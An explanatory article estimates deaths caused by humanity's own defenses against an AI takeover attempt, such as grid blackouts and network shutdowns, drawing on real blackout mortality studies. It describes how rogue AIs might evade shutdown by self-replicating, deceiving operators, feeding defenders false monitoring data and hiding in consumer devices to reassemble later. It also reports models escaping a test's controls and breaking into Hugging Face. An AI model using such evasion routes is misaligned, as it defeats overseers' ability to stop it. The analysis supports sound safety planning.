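# Deaths caused by humanity's own defense against an AI takeover attempt

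## What would a defense against an AI takeover shut down or destroy?

An AI takeover attempt is an effort by one or more AI systems to seize control from humans against the intentions of those who built or run them. A defensive response is any action people take to stop such an attempt, from isolating one machine to using nuclear weapons. The defense could itself kill people, though most writing about AI takeover concerns the people an AI might kill. A government that cut a region's electricity to stop an AI would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps there, and patients could die while the AI was still running elsewhere.

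Nobody has ever defended against an AI takeover attempt, so there are no recorded deaths from such a defense. The evidence comes from comparable disasters (such as blackouts and wartime attacks on power grids), exercises in which people play out a crisis, and models. For some questions, we have only informed guesses.

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research institute RAND, uses the term in much the same way. The narrower term "loss of control" means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, takes that definition from the International AI Safety Report and uses it as the basis for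 what he presents as the first scheme for matching the severity of the response to that of the incident.

An AI can go rogue and still fall well short of attempting a takeover, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. They got past the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They roamed the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who is sponsoring a bill on the subject and so is not a neutral source. These were research models running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products, as Gulf News pointed out in *AI's kill switch*.

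### Why switching off one machine would not be enough

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run it on suitable hardware. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that the sites that could run a rogue AI are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it. Strong systems already run across many computers at once, which is why Axios concluded in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that they have no single off switch.

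Some of those computers may also be out of reach. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned that AI can run on computing power outside US jurisdiction, or with no human in charge of it, according to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help If AI Goes Rogue*. Palisade Research found that AI models can copy themselves onto other machines without human help, as Landymore reported in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

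Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating options and why each might fail. Monitoring fails if the AI conceals what it is doing. Revoking its passwords and access fails if it holds credentials no human knows about. The developer can shut down the model, but copies may be running on machines the developer does not control. The operator of a data center can shut down the building, unless the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. Authorities can order network companies to disconnect the site, but this fails if they miss one connection. The last option is to cut the site off from the electrical grid. Colgan and colleagues call this the least precise and costliest step, and backup power can still keep the data center running.

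Colgan and colleagues argue that these steps could all fail together because an AI working against its operators would be trying to make that happen, by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown and by feeding them false monitoring data. They also concede that if an AI can set itself up on new machines faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, cutting the power to the old ones probably won't work.

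When a narrow measure fails, defenders have to try a broader one, which can endanger bystanders. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that a broader shutdown may do more collateral damage. Disconnecting a data center, for example, affects everyone whose software runs there, while disconnecting one chip affects whoever was using it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists last-resort ideas for further research, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. It also says that finding the hardware a rogue AI runs on could be "effectively impossible".

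### What an AI depends on, and who else depends on it

Gruetzemacher reasons that an AI needs physical things to run, whatever form it takes, and that containing it means taking those things away. He lists five, roughly in order of how much collateral damage shutting them down would cause.

- Data centers house the computers that large AI systems run on. They also run a great deal of ordinary software, and some services now rely on the AI models themselves, so that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services, as IT Brew noted in *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*.
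- Networks let copies of an AI spread and coordinate. People use the same networks for industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions, to take the examples Vermeer gives.
- Autonomous robots would let an AI act in the physical world. Few people's survival depends on robots today, so third place looks high. It makes more sense in an economy where robots do much of the work.
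- Production covers the factories that could supply an AI with chips, parts and more robots. Factories also make medicines, processed food and the chemicals that clean drinking water.
- Power generation and distribution keeps the other four going, along with hospital equipment, water pumps, refrigerators and much of the world's heating.

Gruetzemacher thinks an AI operating on a global scale would need all five, while a local one might survive on fewer. The five overlap with critical infrastructure, the systems a population needs to stay alive and functioning. People get food and medical care through networks, factories and power lines that an AI would also use.

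Much of the risk to civilians comes from not knowing where the AI is. The overlap would matter less if defenders knew exactly which machines to switch off, but Gruetzemacher does not assume they would. He thinks indiscriminate disruption may well be necessary, and he attributes the worry about widespread collateral damage to that possibility.

### Three classes of containment

Containment means stopping a rogue AI from acting or spreading by cutting off what it runs on, without necessarily removing the AI. Gruetzemacher divides containment into three classes but acknowledges that the boundaries between them are unclear.

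Class 0 covers monitoring, isolating particular systems, and anything else up to the shutdown of a single facility. His example is an agent in one data center that spreads malware through previously unknown software flaws until someone detects and terminates it. The malware might do serious damage, but the response would hurt hardly anyone unless the facility ran something that people's lives depended on.

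Class 1 measures target networks and computing on a larger scale. Authorities might shut down a whole cloud region (a group of data centers serving one part of the world), break network connections selectively or broadly, or recall robots. Gruetzemacher expects the step up from Class 0 to be abrupt, because an AI that has escaped one data center has probably reached many, so an incident that required closing only two or three would be unusual. He also notes that these measures work only if the AI depends on machines that authorities can reach, and a sophisticated adversary may have spread to consumer devices. Even this class of measures could harm many people, because supply chains rely so heavily on digital systems that he thinks an outage lasting days could cause tremendous shocks or a complete breakdown.

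Class 2 is the widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, above all power and production, such as blacking out a national grid to stop an AI that had embedded itself throughout the country. Nuclear weapons could bring about the same conditions, as could a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Gruetzemacher describes the collateral damage as "likely affecting billions via disrupted medical, food, and water supply", but he doesn't estimate how many people would die. The figure is his judgment about how many people rely on those systems, and he doesn't support it with a model or a past disaster. He would reserve Class 2 for when humanity is about to lose control permanently, and his general rule is that the harm from an incident should be on the scale of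 the harm from the response.

Countermeasure AI, software that hunts down the rogue AI or competes with it for computing power, would do the least physical damage. Vermeer judges it less destructive to human infrastructure than a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) or an internet shutdown, but highly speculative. An AI with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might also escape human control.

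### Automatic circuit breakers and authorized escalation

People can lose control of AI systems without any AI seeking it. Gruetzemacher gives the example of many AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise and draining a critical resource, such as energy or financial liquidity, before anyone can intervene. He calls this accidental loss of control. It requires different means of response from the adversarial kind he contrasts it with, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control.

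For accidents, he proposes circuit breakers, which act automatically when a system passes a preset limit and which operators can reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, parts of the electrical grid disconnect themselves when its frequency strays too far from normal, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. All of these work because the trouble stops once the connection breaks, and no adversary is looking for a way around the break.

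Gruetzemacher wants escalation in adversarial cases, meaning a planned series of increasingly severe steps. Each step is authorized at a higher political level than the last and stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. He borrows the structure from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy. He thinks circuit breakers could be installed now with fairly little political difficulty, but that preparing for escalation requires the kind of authority that states reserve for national security.

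The distinction affects how many people die, because a circuit breaker that trips by mistake causes only a short interruption until someone resets it, while an escalatory shutdown has no fixed end. This is one reason Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false positive would itself be a catastrophe. He allows an exception, with extreme thresholds, for cases where people can no longer carry out containment at all.

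He acknowledges that his scheme gives no method for telling the two kinds of incident apart while one is happening. He also describes an accident that resembles an attack, in which deeply embedded AI systems begin to coordinate with no strategy behind it. Officials who mistook such an accident for an attack could keep a blackout in place for weeks, waiting to verify the defeat of an enemy that did not exist. That would be a false alarm, meaning a defensive response launched when no takeover attempt was under way, or when the threat was not what people took it for.

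### Why the lights might stay off

Containment only restricts the AI, so neutralization must then remove it permanently before people can safely restore power and networks. Gruetzemacher insists on this order because restoring them with the AI still present would put everyone back roughly where they were before containment began.

If the takeover attempt is an accident, neutralizing the systems may only require disabling whatever mechanism let them coordinate, but neutralizing an adversary could be very hard. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that has hidden pieces of itself across many consumer devices, along with a simple program that monitors the news for signs that containment is ending and then reassembles the AI, which would have learned from its first failure. The scenario is hypothetical, but defenders would have to rule out something like it before they could say they had finished, and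 it's not obvious how they would.

Leaving some of the containment in place indefinitely, or replacing the affected computers and network equipment, is almost certain to work. Authorities might, for instance, restore electricity but keep networks disconnected. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage from the AI had come close to threatening humanity's existence, and he expects people to be strongly tempted to switch everything back on once the AI seemed inactive.

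The length of an outage depends less on how fast engineers can repair a grid than on how fast someone can confirm that the AI has been neutralized. Gruetzemacher says the damage from containment grows the longer neutralization takes. Hospital generators eventually run out of fuel, and city shops run out of food. How long people could survive would depend on preparation. Resilience to containment means being prepared to keep people alive while the infrastructure is down.

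### How a response kills

A defensive response can kill directly, by withdrawing services, or by provoking retaliation.

Direct deaths are those caused by the defensive action itself. For example, a missile that destroys a data center kills the workers inside and perhaps people in the street. These deaths are the easiest to count and to attribute to someone, and they would probably be the smallest category unless the defense included nuclear strikes on populated areas.

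Cutting off a service can kill people far from the target. A power cut may stop a ventilator, and a network failure may keep an emergency call from reaching an ambulance. A long outage also endangers healthy people, because water treatment and food deliveries fail. The death toll depends on how many people lose the service, for how long, and what backups they have. Class 1 and Class 2 measures would kill mainly through this loss of services.

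A response that crosses a border could provoke retaliation, and a response to a widely copied AI very likely would cross one. Gruetzemacher argues that no single country could manage an incident spread across many countries without either cooperating with the others or violating their sovereignty. In the worst case, the retaliation would be nuclear. Vermeer writes that a HEMP attack launched without warning would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war and could draw a nuclear reply from adversaries and even from partners. Most responses would provoke no retaliation, but one that did could kill more people than everything else combined.

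### Which deaths belong to the response

Suppose an AI attacks, a government cuts the power, and many people die. Gruetzemacher separates the damage done by containment from the damage done by the AI, but he gives no method for sorting individual deaths. By the usual test of causation, the response caused a death if the person would have lived had nobody responded.

For a given place and period, let N be the number of people who would have died without the incident, A the number who would have died if the AI had attacked and nobody had responded, and D the number who actually died. Excess deaths, the standard measure after a disaster, are D − N, which combines the effects of the attack and the response. The net effect of the response on deaths is D − A, which is negative if the response saved more people than it killed.

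Even the net effect doesn't show how many people the defense killed. Suppose, as an invented example, that N is 1,000, A is 51,000 and D is 21,000. The episode caused 20,000 excess deaths, and the response saved 30,000 lives on balance. Now suppose that all 20,000 died because the power was off, but that the AI would have killed 15,000 of them anyway. Humanity's own defense then killed the other 5,000, who would otherwise have lived, and saved 35,000 other people. A defender of the decision would cite the 30,000 lives saved on balance, but the families of the 5,000 would not accept that as an answer.

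In a false alarm there was no attack to stop, so A equals N and the response caused every excess death. At the other extreme, if an AI was about to black out the country and the government did so an hour earlier, the government caused few deaths that would not have happened anyway. Someone who blames the AI for all the deaths because it forced the choice can still want to know how many of them resulted from that choice.

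Nobody can observe A, because what would have happened without the response depends on what the AI would have done next, and there are no records of that. Statisticians can estimate N from the death records of earlier years, and they use it to calculate excess deaths after a blackout. Those blackouts didn't involve an AI, so the figures apply to a defensive response only if we assume the AI would have left the power on.

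### How many people a takeover might kill

Ryan Greenblatt offers one of the more detailed guesses at how many people an AI takeover would kill in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He assumes that the takeover succeeds, meaning that AIs acting egregiously against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. In that case, he expects about 50% of living people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. These are his own estimates, not based on data or a formal model. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

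He breaks the estimate down by cause.

| Cause of death | Chance that many or most people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by the AIs | about 25% | about 15% | about 30% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people | about 8% | about 4% | no figure |
| The takeover itself | no figure | about 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | about 25%, if expansion does not cause extinction |

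In an industrial expansion, AIs build on such a scale that the Earth becomes unlivable, for example by boiling the oceans, and people die as a byproduct. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone by default, but that the AIs would give up very little by keeping humans alive. Doing so would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a slight motive to spare people could be enough. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that such a motive exists, and about a 20% chance that it fails to help for some other reason, such as AIs competing too hard with each other to act on it. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough, which he raises a little because some AIs might care a good deal more than slightly.

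Deaths from the takeover itself are those that help an AI gain or keep power. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI might kill more people than a stronger one because it would find it harder to win without doing so.

He combines the causes by taking the 25% chance of extinction and assuming that about 35% of people die in the other 75% of cases. That adds roughly 25 percentage points, for a total of about 50%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that an AI would have a slight motive to keep people alive. One commenter on the notes put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make expected deaths far higher.

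The notes contain almost nothing about the defense. Greenblatt counts failed takeover attempts, which he says could kill many people before one succeeds, but he gives no separate figure for people killed by efforts to stop the AI. Some of those deaths may be included in his 25% for the takeover itself, but the notes don't give enough detail to separate them. His estimate also assumes that the AI eventually wins, so it leaves out the case in which people cut the power, millions die in the blackout, and humans keep control for good.

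## How many people would die if the power were cut?

In the best-studied blackouts of up to a few days, the power cut and the weather around it killed an estimated 3 to 28 people per million residents. Nobody has measured the deaths from a national outage lasting months, and the evidence for one consists of models of crop yields and food trade, along with a much-repeated claim that nine in ten Americans would die within a year.

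### What fails, and when

People who depend on powered medical equipment at home are in danger first. A home ventilator or oxygen concentrator may run for a few hours on batteries, if it has any. Over 3% of older Americans use electrical medical equipment at home, according to *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*. In New York City, 7.6% of households include someone who does, and in some neighborhoods nearly 17%, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Gruetzemacher writes that losing power infrastructure could directly affect life support equipment for billions of people. That figure looks far too high for users of such equipment alone.

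A power cut makes buildings dangerous within hours. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes how the city's 2003 blackout stopped elevators and the pumps that lift drinking water in buildings of more than six floors. Rescuers freed people from elevators about 800 times, according to *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*. Air conditioning also stops, as do most gas furnaces, because their fans and controls need electricity. BuzzFeed News reported that Texans who lost power in 2021 heated their homes with gas ovens, grills, running cars and burning furniture, and that some died of carbon monoxide poisoning.

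Hospitals switch to diesel generators within seconds and typically have fuel for a few days, but a generator may not run the whole building, and hospitals still need water and staff. Outpatient clinics are less likely to have backup power. Dialysis patients, who usually need their blood cleaned three times a week, are in danger within days if their clinic closes. In Houston they arrived at emergency rooms struggling to breathe. Ambulances there couldn't answer every call, partly because hospitals on emergency power were slow to admit the patients waiting outside.

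Tap water usually keeps running for perhaps a day after the power fails, because utilities store it in towers and hilltop reservoirs and gravity keeps the pressure up. After that, the pumps need power or diesel. If the pressure drops, dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes, so the utility tells people to boil their water, which many of them can't do without electricity. Sewage pumps fail too, and sewage backs up into streets, basements and rivers.

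Food stays safe for about four hours in a closed refrigerator and about two days in a full freezer. Most insulin keeps for around a month at room temperature, so a pharmacy that can't open or restock is a greater danger to a diabetic than a warm refrigerator.

Filling stations can't pump fuel out of their underground tanks without power. Trucks then run out of fuel and stop delivering food to shops, which hold only a few days' stock, and diesel to hospitals and waterworks. The backup systems therefore start failing at about the same time. Until then, the outage mostly kills people who are frail, ill or unlucky, but after about a week without outside supplies it threatens everyone.

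### Why a dead grid restarts slowly

A large power plant needs electricity to run its own pumps, fans and controls, so most plants can't start on a dead grid. Engineers begin with the few that can, often hydroelectric dams or small gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. They use one of these to energize a line to a bigger plant, start that plant, and connect some customers.

Engineers restarting the grid have to add customers in small blocks because supply and demand must match from second to second. If they connect too many at once, the power plant shuts down automatically and they may have to begin again. Reconnected neighborhoods also draw more power than they did before the outage, since every refrigerator and heater starts at the same time. The restart produces several separate islands of working grid, which engineers must synchronize before joining them.

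A country can restore nearly all its power within a day if the equipment is intact, as Spain did in 2025. Spain lost power at 12:33 p.m. on April 28 and had 55% of its supply back by 10:55 p.m., according to *Blackout in Spain*. It had about 99% back by 7 a.m. the next day. But Spain could draw on working grids in France and Morocco. A country that cut its power at the same time as its neighbors would have to restart alone.

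A deliberate shutdown could be orderly and leave the equipment undamaged, unlike a storm or a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). But operators normally restart a grid using computers and communication links, and a rogue AI might have got into both, so crews might have to throw switches by hand at one substation after another. This work would add to the time spent confirming that the AI was neutralized.

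### Deaths in four real blackouts

Officials usually count a death only when a doctor or coroner links it to the disaster. If someone's heart fails in a house left cold by a power cut, the death may be recorded as an ordinary heart attack. So researchers estimate excess deaths instead.

New York City's health department counted six deaths over the two days of the 2003 blackout, mostly from carbon monoxide (Simply Statistics, *The power of power*, 2012). Anderson and Bell estimated about 90 extra deaths in *Lights out* (2012). They fitted a statistical model to the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season, day of the week and long-term trends, and measured how far deaths on August 14 and 15 departed from it. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and all other deaths by 25% (12% to 41%), for an overall rise of 28%. Accidents are a small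 share of deaths, so most of the extra deaths must have been from illness.

Anderson and Bell also checked whether the blackout had only killed people who would have died a few days later anyway. If it had, deaths should have dipped afterwards, but they stayed slightly high for the rest of August.

The model can't show how each person died. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists several suspected causes, including stair climbing, slow ambulances, and closed shops and pharmacies. People aged 65 to 74 were affected most.

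The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal lasted about ten hours in mild weather, and officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used a model trained on deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the outage. Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted over three days (95% credible interval 28 to 300), many of them among women aged 85 and over. Almost none of these excess deaths occurred on the day of the blackout. Portugal had no clear rise in deaths.

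Over the full week, Spain's estimated excess deaths fell to 72, with an interval from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people died a few days early, an effect that did not appear in New York.

Spain's national epidemiology center reached a similar estimate but was more cautious about it. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths over three days, with an interval from −35 to 330. That excess ranked twelfth among 162 three-day periods at the same time of year across six years, so one that large can easily arise by chance. The Spanish blackout probably killed more than seven people, but the estimate of 167 is uncertain.

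For several days, the outage also stopped civil registries from sending death notifications to the monitoring system. In a longer blackout, the officials deciding whether to keep the power off might have no idea how many people it was killing.

In 2021, a severe winter storm and a collapse in power generation left more than two-thirds of Texans without electricity, for an average of 42 hours. The state's final count was 246 deaths: 148 direct, 92 indirect and 6 possible (Svitek 2022). Cold exposure killed 161 people (Insurance Journal 2022). Another 22 died on icy roads, 19 from carbon monoxide and 10 in fires. A further 25 died when existing illnesses worsened, for instance because they missed dialysis or lost their oxygen supply.

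Texas counted a death only if a medical certifier had verified its link to the storm, according to the state's health department (Texas DSHS, 2021). Julius Gonzales, who was 80, drove to his dialysis appointment and found the clinic closed because it had no power. He died at home in the cold the next night, and his death certificate gave cardiovascular disease as the cause. BuzzFeed News estimated that 702 more people than expected died in the worst week (426 to 978), leaving out deaths from COVID-19. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist who specializes in excess deaths, later put the total at 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). The state replied that such figures are a statistical exercise, while its own number is a count. That's true, but the state's count will miss people because it depends on what relatives happened to tell a coroner.

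Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, and by the end of the year households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity, Healthcare Dive reported. *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths* explains that the official death toll stood at 64 for months because it included only people whose death certificates mentioned the hurricane.

Researchers then produced estimates from 910 to 4,645. *Excess deaths and Hurricane María* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2020) gives the lowest (interval 440 to 1,390). It compares monthly death records with what 2010–16 would predict and finds most of the excess in September and October. According to Puerto Rico Report, another analysis of death records found 1,139 excess deaths, which the researchers considered conservative because they hadn't allowed for the island's shrinking population. Many people left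 after the storm, and a smaller population would normally have fewer deaths, so the same death count implies a larger excess.

Researchers at George Washington University estimated that Hurricane Maria caused 2,975 deaths in Puerto Rico over six months, according to Medical Xpress' *Poor, elderly Puerto Ricans faced a persistent risk of dying* (2018). The government accepted that figure as the official toll.

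The estimate of 4,645 deaths came from a household survey that Kishore and Marqués describe in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*. The survey implied a death rate 62% higher than a year earlier, but the interval for the number of deaths ran from 793 to 8,498. The surveyed households had lost only 38 people, according to a comparison of the studies at the University of Puerto Rico's Mayagüez campus. Each of those deaths represents roughly 350 on the island, so a handful more or fewer would have moved the estimate by thousands. The survey could also have undercounted deaths, because it couldn't reach people who lived alone and died. A later review of all the estimates settled on 3,000 to 3,500 deaths, according to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*.

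The table divides each estimate by the number of residents, whether or not they lost power.

| Blackout | Conditions | Official count | Estimated excess deaths | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | about 10 hours, mild weather | 7 | 147 to 167 over three days | about 3 |
| New York City, 2003 | parts of two days, summer heat | 6 | about 90 | about 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | 42 hours on average, severe cold | 246 | 702 to 814 | 24 to 28 |
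| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 84 days on average, after a hurricane | 64, later 2,975 | 910 to 4,645 | 280 to 1,400 |

### Was it the outage or the weather?

Some of these deaths were due to a hurricane or a freeze, which a government wouldn't cause by cutting the power, so they don't belong in a forecast for a defensive response. Deaths from the outage itself are easier to isolate in New York and Spain than in Texas and Puerto Rico.

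Karlinsky blames the Texas deaths mostly on the outage, because neighboring states had the same storm, kept their power and saw no jump in deaths. That's suggestive, but the neighbors have fewer people, which makes a jump harder to see, and the cold wasn't identical. Most of the people who froze died because of both the cold and the outage, since they would probably have survived the same cold with the heating on, or the same outage in April.

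Nursing homes offer a closer comparison, because some lost power and others nearby didn't. After Hurricane Irma struck Florida in 2017, residents of homes that lost power were about 25% more likely to die within a week than residents of homes that kept it, and about 10% more likely within a month, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*.

*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for 45,439 long-stay residents in Texas, looking at how weekly death rates changed in homes with and without power or water failures. Losing power or water added 0.13 percentage points to a weekly death rate of around 0.5%. Losing both added 0.60 points, though the confidence interval was wide (0.04 to 1.16). Losing power alone made no statistically significant difference. These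 results suggest that a power outage is much more dangerous when the water also fails. However, the study left out the week of the storm and the week after, so it can't rule out immediate deaths from a power failure.

In the Puerto Rico household survey, about one death in ten was attributed to the hurricane itself and a third to delayed or interrupted medical care. That third is about 4.8 deaths per thousand people a year, out of a total of 14.3. The total was about 5.5 higher than the previous year's, so interrupted care could account for most of the increase. But the one-third share is based on only a dozen or so reported deaths, and blocked roads and dead phones interrupted care too, not just power cuts. NLIHC's *Deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria Far Higher than Official Count* reports that 14.4% of households in the same survey couldn't get medicines and 9.5% couldn't use breathing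 equipment that needed electricity.

*How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone et al., 2023) simulated heat waves in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix, each one with and without a blackout lasting several days. The study estimated the temperature people would experience hour by hour, indoors and out, and used it to estimate deaths and medical emergencies. The blackout more than doubled heat deaths in all three cities. In Phoenix, where nearly everyone relies on air conditioning, about 13,000 people died in the simulation, or roughly 0.8% of the city, and more than half the population needed emergency care.

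The Phoenix estimate extrapolates well beyond what is known about heat deaths, because no desert city that size has ever lost its air conditioning in a heat wave. The actual toll could also be lower, since people might drive out of the city or sit in air-conditioned cars until the fuel ran out. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the deaths per million would be about thirty times the Texas rate.

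### Applying New York's figure to the whole country

Suppose a government blacked out the entire United States for two days. About 8,400 people die in the country on a normal day. If deaths rose by 28%, as they did in New York, about 2,350 extra people would die each day:

8,400 × 0.28 × 2 ≈ 4,700 extra deaths

This estimate is very rough because of the uncertainty in the New York study alone. The study's interval for the rise in non-accidental deaths, 12% to 41%, gives a total anywhere from about 2,000 to 6,900. Spain's estimated rise was lower, at 4.2% over three days. The same rise in the United States would mean about 1,060 extra deaths over the same period, but Spain's rise may have been due to chance. Simply Statistics made the same kind of calculation for a 2012 blackout in Baltimore and got 14 deaths over three days, but called the assumption that New York's rate applied there "a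 BIG if".

New York's 2003 blackout happened in August, in a dense city that has many tall buildings and depends on trains. A farming county would have different problems. Most of the country also still had power in 2003, whereas a national blackout would leave nowhere to send patients.

Multiplying the daily figure by 30 or 365 would be a mistake. New York's 28% increase happened while hospital generators still had fuel, shops still had food and residents knew help was coming. Without those things, the death rate could climb steeply. It could also fall for a while if the most vulnerable people died in the first days and the rest got better at coping. A constant 28% increase for a year would mean about 860,000 extra deaths, around a quarter of 1% of the population. The best-known prediction for a year without power is that 90% of the population would die, more than 300 times as many.

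### Would most Americans die within a year?

The prediction that about 90% of Americans would die in the year after an electromagnetic pulse attack is usually credited to the US EMP Commission, a panel Congress created to study such attacks. It came up at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2008. Rep. Roscoe Bartlett had been reading an advance copy of *One Second After*, a William Forstchen novel with that death toll, and he asked the commission's chairman, William Graham, whether the figure was realistic. Graham answered that the commission thought it was in the correct range.

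Graham reasoned that the country could probably support only about 30 million people as a basically rural economy, which was then about ten percent of the population. He acknowledged that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country that size. The commission's 2008 report on critical infrastructure warned that many people might die if large parts of the grid stayed down, but gave no such percentage. By 2017, Graham and Peter Pry, the commission's chief of staff, were telling Congress that a long blackout could kill up to 90% of Americans within a year.

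The number began in a novel and rests on a rough judgment about how many people could live off the land. It did not come from a model of food stocks, water, migration or foreign aid. The judgment is open to question, since the 1900 census counted 76 million Americans when hardly any of them had electricity. But those Americans had horses, wells, coal stoves, steam trains and many more farmers, which a modern city could not acquire in the few weeks before its food ran out.

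Other critics reject the premise that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would black out the whole country for a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded in 2019 that a HEMP would probably cause a regional blackout instead. That finding is relevant to how likely the scenario is, but not to how many people would die if a government deliberately kept a whole country's power off.

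I'd be surprised by 90%, but there's no good basis for ruling it out either.

### How much food would be left?

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) uses a statistical model to estimate how harvests would change if the world lost its electrical infrastructure. The model relates yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat to inputs such as fertilizer, pesticides and machinery. In the model, yields fell by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop, in the first year, when farmers rationed their remaining stocks of these inputs. After the stocks ran out, yields fell by 35% to 48%. Some regions in Europe, the Americas and Asia lost as much as 75%, while most African countries lost less because their farms use fewer industrial inputs.

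These are enormous losses, but half the world's grain would still grow. Much of today's harvest feeds animals or becomes fuel, so people could in principle eat more of it directly. But the model covers only what grows in fields, not whether anyone could mill the grain and move it to a city.

Smaller harvests would also leave less food for countries that rely on imports. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn et al., 2025) uses a network model of trade in the same four crops, which provide about 60% of the calories people eat. In its simulation of a global loss of infrastructure, most countries lost between a quarter and half of their imports. This estimate reflects only the smaller harvests, and broken ports, idle ships and failed payment systems would cut trade further.

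Neither study estimates deaths. Both assume that the whole world loses its industry for a long time, which is far worse than one country shutting down a grid it can later restart. They are most relevant to the extreme case in Gruetzemacher's scheme, a worldwide shutdown of power and production that nobody dares to reverse. In that case, famine could kill far more people than failed medical equipment. Whether the 90% claim was close to correct would depend mainly on how much of the remaining food reached people.

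### What drives the toll

The death toll would depend mostly on how long the power was out, because a city's supplies are limited. A second day without power is worse than the first, but the day a city loses its water or stops getting fuel could be worse than all the days before it. In an ordinary shortage, utilities try to rotate outages so that nobody goes without power for long. This didn't work in Houston's Harris County in 2021, where the average outage lasted 49 hours (University of Houston, 2021). Rotating outages wouldn't contain an AI, since it could keep running wherever the power was on.

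A short outage could kill several times as many people in one season as in another, and defenders wouldn't get to choose the season. Texas's outage in February killed roughly eight times as many people per million as Spain's in April, partly because it lasted longer. If the Phoenix model is even roughly right, the difference between seasons could be far larger.

Advance warning would give people time to charge batteries, fill bathtubs, collect medicines and move patients who can't manage without power. American nursing homes tend to send short-stay residents home before a forecast disaster. But warning the public would also alert the AI, so a government might decide that it was too risky.

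A larger blackout affects more people and also leaves fewer places able to send help. A city that loses power alone can borrow generators, fuel trucks and ambulances from the next one. When all of Texas froze, the usual help from other Texas cities never came, because those cities were in trouble too. Poorer places also recover more slowly. After Hurricane Maria, the added risk of dying lasted longest in the poorest parts of Puerto Rico, even though the rest of the United States could still send help. A country that cut its own power at the same time as its neighbors would have to rely on what it had stored beforehand.

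## How many people would die if the internet were cut?

No study estimates how many people would die in a global internet shutdown. The closest evidence comes from outages that each affected a single hospital, phone company or country, and in nearly all of them people could still get help from somewhere that had a connection.

A network shutdown would at first be much less dangerous than a blackout, because ventilators, refrigerators, water pumps and furnaces would keep running. The first deaths would be among people who couldn't call an ambulance and patients whose doctors couldn't see their test results. If the shutdown lasted for weeks, medicines and food might also stop arriving.

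Many essential services don't use the public internet. Phone companies, hospitals and utilities have private networks, but these often share cables and equipment with the public internet. How many of these private networks failed would depend on how governments carried out the shutdown.

### How long can people manage by hand?

| Service | What stops or slows | What people can do instead | How long that works |
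|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Calls carried over data networks | Use a radio or an older landline, or go to a fire station | Indefinitely, but help arrives late from the first minute |
| Hospital records and laboratories | Patient histories, scans, test results, drug orders | Write on paper and carry results by hand | Weeks, with fewer patients and more mistakes |
| Pharmacies | Electronic prescriptions, insurance checks, reordering | Accept paper prescriptions and cash | Days to weeks, until stock runs out |
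| Payments | Cards, cash machines, wages | Use cash or give credit | Days for households with little cash |
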